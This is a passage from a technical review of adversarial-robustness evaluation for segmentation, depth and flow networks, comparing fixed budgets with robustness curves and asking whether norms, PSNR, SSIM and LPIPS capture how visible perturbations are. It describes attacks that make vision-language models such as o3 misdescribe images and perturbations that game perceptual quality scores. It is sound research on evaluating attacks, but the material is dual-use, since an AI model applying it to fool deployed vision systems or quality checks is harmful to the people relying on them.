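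### One budget or a whole curve

Suppose two networks are each tested on four images, and the smallest caps that make 99% of the labels wrong are:

- network A: 1, 9, 10 and 12 grey levels;
- network B: 3, 4, 5 and 6 grey levels.

At a budget of two grey levels, A fails on one image and B on none, so B looks more robust. At eight levels, A still fails on only one image, but B fails on all four.

Halmosi and Jelasity found a real case of this when they compared PGD-AT-100 with CIRA+AT-3, a network trained against attacks on its internal features as well as its output. Very small perturbations succeeded on fewer images with CIRA+AT-3, so it was the better network for caps below about 0.015 (3.8 grey levels). PGD-AT-100 was better at larger caps. Studies with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 could therefore each correctly recommend a different network.

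A robustness curve plots, for each value of the norm, the share of images whose smallest known perturbation is larger, so there is no need to choose a single budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues argued for reporting whole curves for classifiers. Segmentation needs a separate curve for each share of wrong pixels, μ, and Halmosi and colleagues published curves for μ = 90% and μ = 99%.

The curves for 90% are probably too high. The attacks all aimed for 99%, and the researchers reused the same perturbations for the lower level. An attack that aimed for 90% could have stopped earlier.

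### When pixel error and mIoU disagree

The choice of damage measure can also reverse a ranking, and mIoU itself has two versions. The usual class-wise version adds up each class's intersections and unions over all the images, then divides the total intersection by the total union. The image-wise version computes the scores for each image and then averages them. Suppose an attack leaves the prediction of a 9,000-pixel bird intact in one photograph and erases that of a 100-pixel bird in another. The class-wise score for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 99%. The image-wise score is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%.

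Halmosi and colleagues compared both versions on Pascal VOC, using the most damaging of their ten attacks on each image:

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network from Croce's group | 70.57% | 32.66% | 12.89% |
| PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images | 46.15% | 5.88% | 13.31% |

The first network scores much higher on pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU, but slightly lower on image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that it trades protection of small objects for protection of large ones. In their example images, attacks remove small birds from the segmentation but leave a large one mostly intact.

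Pixel accuracy also overstates the PSPNet's robustness. Background makes up 74% of the dataset's pixels, and excluding it lowers the network's accuracy under attack from 46.15% to 9.06%. A minimum-norm attack that counts wrong pixels has the same bias, because at μ = 50% it could succeed on many of these images without changing the prediction for any object.

### The 2025 benchmark

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* is the broadest comparison of segmentation networks so far, with 76 trained networks, and it uses fixed budgets. It attacks each network with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps, and the network's score is its lowest mIoU under the three attacks. The L-infinity budget is the usual 8/255.

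Almost every network failed completely at the cap of eight grey levels, so the benchmark couldn't rank them. They failed because the cap is roughly 15 to 35 times the change an attacker needs against an ordinary network. The minimum-norm attack ALMAProx made 99% of labels wrong with median changes of 0.24 to 0.51 grey levels.

The L2 attacks did separate the networks. Those with a higher mIoU on clean images generally also had a higher mIoU under attack. SegFormer and InternImage kept some of their performance with large backbones, but size wasn't decisive, since Mask2Former did better than InternImage with far fewer parameters.

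The benchmark's conclusion that segmentation networks seem slightly more robust to L2 attacks is less secure, because the L2 budget is unclear. The implementation notes give it as 64, with steps of 0.1, while the captions for ADE20K and Pascal VOC give 8/255. On a 512 × 512 image with colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 64 would allow a root-mean-square change of 18 grey levels. That limit would include every perturbation that the 8/255 cap allows, so an ideal L2 attack would do at least as much damage as any attack under the cap.

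The limit of 64 may be in grey levels, which would make the root-mean-square limit only 0.07 levels. Or the attack may never have come near its limit, since 20 steps of length 0.1 cover a distance of at most 2. In either case the L2 attacks would have been weaker, which may be why their results differed between the networks.

A minimum-norm benchmark would distinguish between fragile networks without anyone guessing a suitable perturbation budget, but it would take more computation. ALMAProx takes 500 steps per image, and Rony and colleagues needed about 24 hours to attack their largest network on the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

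### A threshold for depth or flow

Depth and flow networks don't produce labels, so a researcher has to decide how large an error counts as damage. For flow, the researcher could use an existing convention for outliers. Agnihotri and colleagues report the share of flow vectors that are outliers, using thresholds of 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. A minimum-norm attack could search for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the vectors outliers.

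For depth, suppose that an attack succeeds at a pixel if it raises the predicted depth by at least 10%, and succeeds on an image if it does so at 99% of the pixels. If dᵢ is the original prediction and fᵢ the new one, the condition at each pixel is

1.1 − fᵢ/dᵢ ≤ 0.

ALMAProx could probably use this in place of its score ratio, because it needs only a quantity with a useful gradient that becomes negative when the attack succeeds. Take four pixels:

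| Original depth | Depth under attack | Increase | 1.1 − fᵢ/dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.6 m | 12% | −0.02 |
| 10 m | 11.2 m | 12% | −0.02 |
| 20 m | 21.6 m | 8% | 0.02 |
| 40 m | 45.0 m | 12.5% | −0.025 |

The attack has succeeded at three of the four pixels and would increase the weight on the third pixel. With a threshold of 5% it would already have succeeded at all four, and with 15% at none. The smallest cap for this image therefore depends heavily on a threshold that the researcher made up.

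Wong and colleagues' depth results can't answer this question, because their attack aimed at exact depths. It aimed to move the scene 10% farther with a cap of 0.002 and moved it by perhaps 6.7%, which passes a 5% threshold but not a 10% one. An attacker who only had to pass the 10% threshold could aim beyond it and might succeed with the same cap. Overshooting made DAG a poor attack on exact depth targets, but it wouldn't matter here.

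For segmentation, the researcher only has to choose what share of the pixels must be wrong, but for depth they also have to choose the size of the error. Requiring an average increase of 10% in predicted depth would reduce the problem to a single condition, as in classification, but an attack could then succeed by making 1% of the pixels look eleven times as far away and leaving the rest unchanged.

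## What norms say about visibility

Researchers who treat a small norm as a sign of low attack cost usually rely on an argument about concealment. They reason that people can't see a small perturbation and so won't stop the attack, while a larger one would be visible and put the attacker at greater risk. Wong and colleagues, for example, describe their depth perturbations as visually imperceptible at a cap of 0.02.

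### What the norms ignore

In 2018, Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter argued that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In its summary of their argument, the German AI institute appliedAI says an attacker can make an image that is close to the original in norm but looks very different, or one that is far away in norm but looks much the same.

Shuffling the entries of a perturbation, or flipping their signs, can change how visible it is but leaves its L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms unchanged. For example, brightening every colour value of a photograph by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, gives the same four norms as moving each value up or down by 0.05 at random. The brightened photograph looks like a slightly longer exposure, which most people wouldn't notice without the original beside it, while the randomly changed one has grain all over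 it.

A change can be hard to see even if its norm is large. If a picture shows a fence with black and white columns one pixel wide, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, the most that any value can change, but the fence looks the same. A small norm also doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see, because the L0, L1 and L2 norms let an attacker concentrate the change in one part of the image. For example, the depth study's L1 norm for 10% scaling would also allow a solid white block on a black background.

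Concentration is less of a problem under a tight cap on the change to each pixel, because a change of one grey level is hard to see however the attacker arranges it. Finding out how large the cap can get before people notice the changes requires an experiment.

### Viewer tests

Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the two images in each pair were the same. In 20 pairs, one image had a perturbation capped at 0.02, and in the other 20 the images were identical. On average, people spotted one of the 20 perturbed pairs.

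This is good evidence that most of the perturbations tested were hard to see, since people missed about 95% of them even with the original available for comparison. But the average of one spotted pair per person could hide a few conspicuous images, because it would be the same if all 28 people had spotted the same pair and missed the rest. Wong and colleagues also don't report how often people saw a difference between identical images. If that happened in 5% of cases too, people weren't detecting the perturbations at all. The paper doesn't say which depth targets the test used either, which matters because replacing a whole scene took nearly three times as much total change as making it look 5% closer.

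Perturbations under smaller caps are presumably at least as hard to see. The test doesn't cover larger caps, images larger than the 640 × 192 pixels used, or attacks such as PCFA that limit only the L2 norm and set no separate limit on each value. The visibility of noise also depends on how large each pixel appears to the viewer, so the result could change in either direction on another screen.

Limiting the perturbation in each frame also does not rule out visible flicker in video. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the attack computes a separate perturbation for each frame, so a colour value could be 0.02 too high in one frame and 0.02 too low in the next. That jump of about 10 grey levels is twice the largest change in either frame, and people can be sensitive to flicker. Wong and colleagues expected no flicker because the noise is invisible in each frame, but nobody in the study watched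 a perturbed video.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two more viewer tests. Its attacks aim to make vision-language models, which answer questions about images, describe one picture as if it were another. In one test, people saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. The table compares the results with those of the depth study.

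| Test | Cap | Perturbed images spotted | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, pairs of images | 5.1 grey levels | 5% | not reported |
| Vision-language models, single images | 8 grey levels | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Vision-language models, single images | 16 grey levels | 42% | 2% |

The viewers labelled about 60% of the images correctly at a cap of 8/255 and 70% at 16/255, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the depth test, people could have judged at most 52.5% of the pairs correctly on average, and only if they never flagged an identical pair. Accuracy rises with the cap across these tests, but the tests differ too much to give a reliable curve. The results suggest that a cap of 8/255, which is common in segmentation and in recent depth work, is already large enough for people to notice some perturbations if they are looking for them.

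In the other test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same cap of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues, who developed M-Attack-V2, told them that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed, so the percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how visible each one is.

| Attack | Picked as perturbed | Mean absolute change | Root-mean-square change |
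|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 grey levels | 14.5 grey levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 grey levels | 15.3 grey levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 grey levels | 11.2 grey levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 grey levels | 9.2 grey levels |

The cap can't explain any of these differences, because it was the same for all four attacks. The L1 and L2 norms do better, since they separate the two conspicuous attacks from the two fainter ones. But both norms are slightly higher for SSA-CWA than for AnyAttack, although viewers picked AnyAttack far more often. M-Attack-V2 also has a root-mean-square change about 20% larger than M-Attack's, yet viewers picked the two almost equally often. With only ten viewers, such a small difference in picks means little, but the difference between AnyAttack and SSA-CWA is large.

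### PSNR is the L2 norm in decibels

Many attack papers support a claim of invisibility with PSNR, the measure that Belousov and colleagues reported for their depth attacks. A higher PSNR means that the attacked image is closer to the original. It compares the largest possible colour value with the mean squared change:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² ÷ mean squared change).

On the 0-to-1 scale, the peak is 1 and the mean squared change is ‖δ‖₂²/n, so PSNR is −20 · log₁₀ of the root-mean-square (RMS) change, as in the earlier formula. PCFA's budgets of 0.005 and 0.05 correspond to about 46 and 26 decibels. PSNR falls by 20 decibels when a perturbation becomes ten times as large, and by 6 when it doubles.

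Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, point out that PSNR depends only on the perturbation, so a limit on the L2 norm sets a minimum PSNR. A cap on the change to each pixel value also sets a minimum, because the RMS change can't exceed the cap. The minimum PSNR is about 34 decibels for a cap of 0.02, 30 for 8/255 and 24 for 16/255.

A paper that reports both an L2 norm and a PSNR therefore reports the same measurement twice. Like the L2 norm, PSNR ignores how the changes are arranged across the image. The brightened photograph and the grainy one both have a PSNR of 26 decibels, and so does a black 640 × 192 image with a white block of about 307 pixels, roughly 17 or 18 on each side.

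### SSIM and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. For a clean patch x and an attacked patch y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero. Identical patches score 1.

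Unlike a norm, SSIM takes account of what is already in the picture. If the perturbation doesn't change a patch's average brightness and is unrelated to its content, the formula simplifies to

SSIM = (2σ² + C₂) ÷ (2σ² + s² + C₂),

where σ² is the variance of the clean patch and s² is the variance of the perturbation. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, noise with an RMS change of 0.02 gives an SSIM of 0.73 on a nearly plain wall (a standard deviation of 0.01) and 0.995 on dense leaves (0.2). The noise has the same norm in both places, but the leaves hide it. SSIM also separates the two photographs with equal norms. On a mid-grey version of the same wall, brightening by 0.05 scores 0.995 and random changes of 0.05 score 0.31.

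By this measure, depth perturbations are more likely to go unseen along the edges of objects than on a smooth stretch of road.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces these hand-built comparisons with a neural network. It works in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network trained for classification, and keep the internal features from several layers.
2. Scale the features at each position to unit length.
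3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

Identical images have an LPIPS score of 0. People saw an original image with two distorted versions and picked the version that looked closer to it, and the developers fitted the LPIPS weights to those choices. On separate test data, LPIPS matched people's choices better than SSIM or the L2 distance did.

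### Perceptual distances at equal caps

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 216,000 images, perturbed with caps of 8, 16 and 32/255, for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) measured several methods for stopping vision-language models from working out where a street photograph was taken. Two are perturbations with a cap of 8/255: GeoShield, which changes almost the whole image, and MM-PGD, which changes only the regions that matter most to a scene classifier. Another blurs any text in the photograph.

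| Method and task | Cap | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, evading detectors | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| RAID, evading detectors | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| RAID, evading detectors | 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| MM-PGD, hiding location | 8/255 | 0.99 | 0.035 |
| GeoShield, hiding location | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.273 |
| Text blurring, hiding location | none | 1.00 | 0.006 |

Within RAID, a larger cap means more distortion by both measures. Across attacks, the cap predicts distortion much less well. GeoShield's LPIPS is 7.7 times MM-PGD's, which Jin and colleagues attribute to coverage, since GeoShield changes 99% of pixels and MM-PGD changes 61%. The strength of the changes must matter too. The PSNRs of GeoShield and MM-PGD, 34.2 and 45.5 decibels, correspond to RMS changes of 5.0 and 1.4 grey levels, so the two perturbations also differ widely in L2 norm.

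Text blurring changes some values by 87 grey levels, eleven times GeoShield's largest change, but it has by far the lowest LPIPS because it changes only 0.5% of the pixels. The L2 norm can also be a poor guide to visibility. Jin and colleagues' own method repaints revealing details such as street signs and number plates. Its RMS change is nearly twice GeoShield's, but its LPIPS of 0.109 is less than half GeoShield's.

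The perceptual measures also disagree with each other. RAID's images at 8/255 and GeoShield's have the same SSIM, but GeoShield's LPIPS is three times as high. This comparison is rough because RAID's images are 256 × 256 pixels and GeoShield's street photographs are 2048 × 1024, and the studies may have used different networks to compute LPIPS.

Shirian and colleagues found that, in selected tests on ImageNet photographs, L1 attacks with a cap scored lower than the uncapped originals on two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS. So spreading out a limited total change can make it less noticeable, at least by these measures. GeoShield's change is also spread out, but its total is much larger than MM-PGD's. Visibility seems to depend on the peak and the total together, as well as on where the changes fall.

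### Attacks that fool the perceptual measure

Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, a perturbation can distort its score. appliedAI tested whether this happens by accident. It attacked VGG, an image classifier, with PGD, capped at 0.05, and measured the LPIPS between each original and its attacked version. For comparison, it added perturbations made for other photographs to the same originals. These were similar in size but rarely fooled the classifier.

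When LPIPS also used VGG, it generally gave the real attacks higher distortion scores than the borrowed ones, even though they looked similar. Switching LPIPS to AlexNet shrank the gap from 0.181 to 0.005. appliedAI concedes that a borrowed perturbation may be easier to see because it doesn't match the picture it is added to. That would raise the borrowed scores, so it can't explain why the real attacks scored higher with VGG.

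Changing the network inside LPIPS doesn't always solve the problem. appliedAI also tried Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, and these distorted the scores with other networks too. appliedAI concluded that researchers still need to ask people.

Quality scores are even less reliable under deliberate manipulation. Kuznetsov and colleagues attacked VMAF, a trained quality score widely used in the video industry, by searching for small perturbations that raise it. High-quality images normally score about 85 to 95. With the usual ceiling of 100 switched off, one perturbed image reached 134 at a PSNR of 40 decibels. At around 30 decibels, the L2-limited perturbations raised the score the most but left noticeable artefacts.

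### A perceptual penalty in a 3D attack

*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* uses a perceptual penalty in an attack on dense prediction. The target model, VGGT, outputs depth maps, camera positions and a cloud of 3D points, and the attack trains a generator to make perturbations that collapse the point cloud towards a single point. Late in training, the generator's loss also includes the LPIPS distance between the clean and attacked images and a penalty for any change above the cap.

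| Version of the generator | Damage to the point cloud | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 1.75 | 20.3 dB | 0.512 |
| With the penalty | 1.78 | 29.8 dB | 0.107 |

Damage here is the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The penalty cut LPIPS by almost 80% without weakening the attack. Most of the distortion in the earlier version evidently did not help the attack, and the depth study's L1 norms probably also included a good deal of unneeded change.

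It isn't clear how much of the improvement is perceptual. PSNR rose by 9.5 decibels, so the RMS change fell to about a third, from 0.097 to 0.032. A plain penalty on the L2 norm might also have lowered LPIPS a lot, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Training a generator to lower LPIPS and then using LPIPS to show that the result is invisible also risks the problem seen with VMAF.

The main text gives no value for the cap, but the PSNR implies a minimum. The largest change can't be smaller than the RMS change, so the cap must be at least 0.032, or about 8.3 grey levels. If the same cap applied to the version without the penalty, it must have been at least 0.097, or about 25 grey levels.

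The main text also calls the perturbations visually imperceptible without reporting a viewer test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, M-Attack-V2 had an RMS change of 0.025 at a cap of 8/255, where viewers spotted 27% of the images, and 0.044 at 16/255, where they spotted 42%. The RMS changes of the VGGT perturbations fall between these two values. Their pattern could make them easier or harder to see, but there is little reason to expect from these numbers that all of them would go unnoticed.

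### Whether being seen costs the attacker anything

Hiding a perturbation matters only if someone is looking at the images and would act on what they saw. Nobody checks a self-driving car's camera images one by one before the depth network uses them, so a grainy perturbation that a person would spot at once could still corrupt the depth estimates.

An attack may succeed even if the viewer notices something unusual. Zhao and colleagues tried their perturbed images on o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. In one case, o3 marked the centre of the image as uncertain and inspected it, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target.

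In some settings, people don't mind a large change. Jin and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rather share an original photograph or a version edited to hide private details. They chose the edited version in 106 of 150 responses, although such edits typically change some colour values by more than three quarters of the full range. Shirian and colleagues note that other researchers, including Justin Gilmer's group in 2018, have questioned for some time whether norm limits model security realistically.

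### The case for norms

Norms still have practical advantages over perceptual measures. Anyone with the clean and attacked images can compute the same exact value, whereas an LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it, and a viewer test depends on the people, the screen and the instructions. Norms also take little computation. An attack can enforce a cap by clipping each value, but computing LPIPS requires running a neural network, and there is no simple formula for finding the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance of the clean image.

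An attacker also can't game a norm the way the VMAF attack gamed VMAF, by improving the score while making the picture worse. Lowering a perturbation's L2 norm always makes the perturbation smaller by that measure.

Norm limits are useful for worst-case testing. If a network withstood every perturbation within a cap of 8/255, it would withstand all the invisible ones within that cap, so testers would not need to identify them. It might still fail on harmless changes outside the cap, such as a brighter exposure or a shift of one pixel.

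This use doesn't require the perturbation to be invisible. A person looking at a grainy photograph can still see that a car is about 10 metres away, so a depth network that puts it at 40 metres has failed, even if the grain is visible. Eddoubi and colleagues take this position for their detectors. They decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any of the three caps, and they describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as bounded worst cases. In their control, random noise under the same caps lowered the detectors' ranking score by 10% to 16%, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so visible grain alone doesn't account for the failures.
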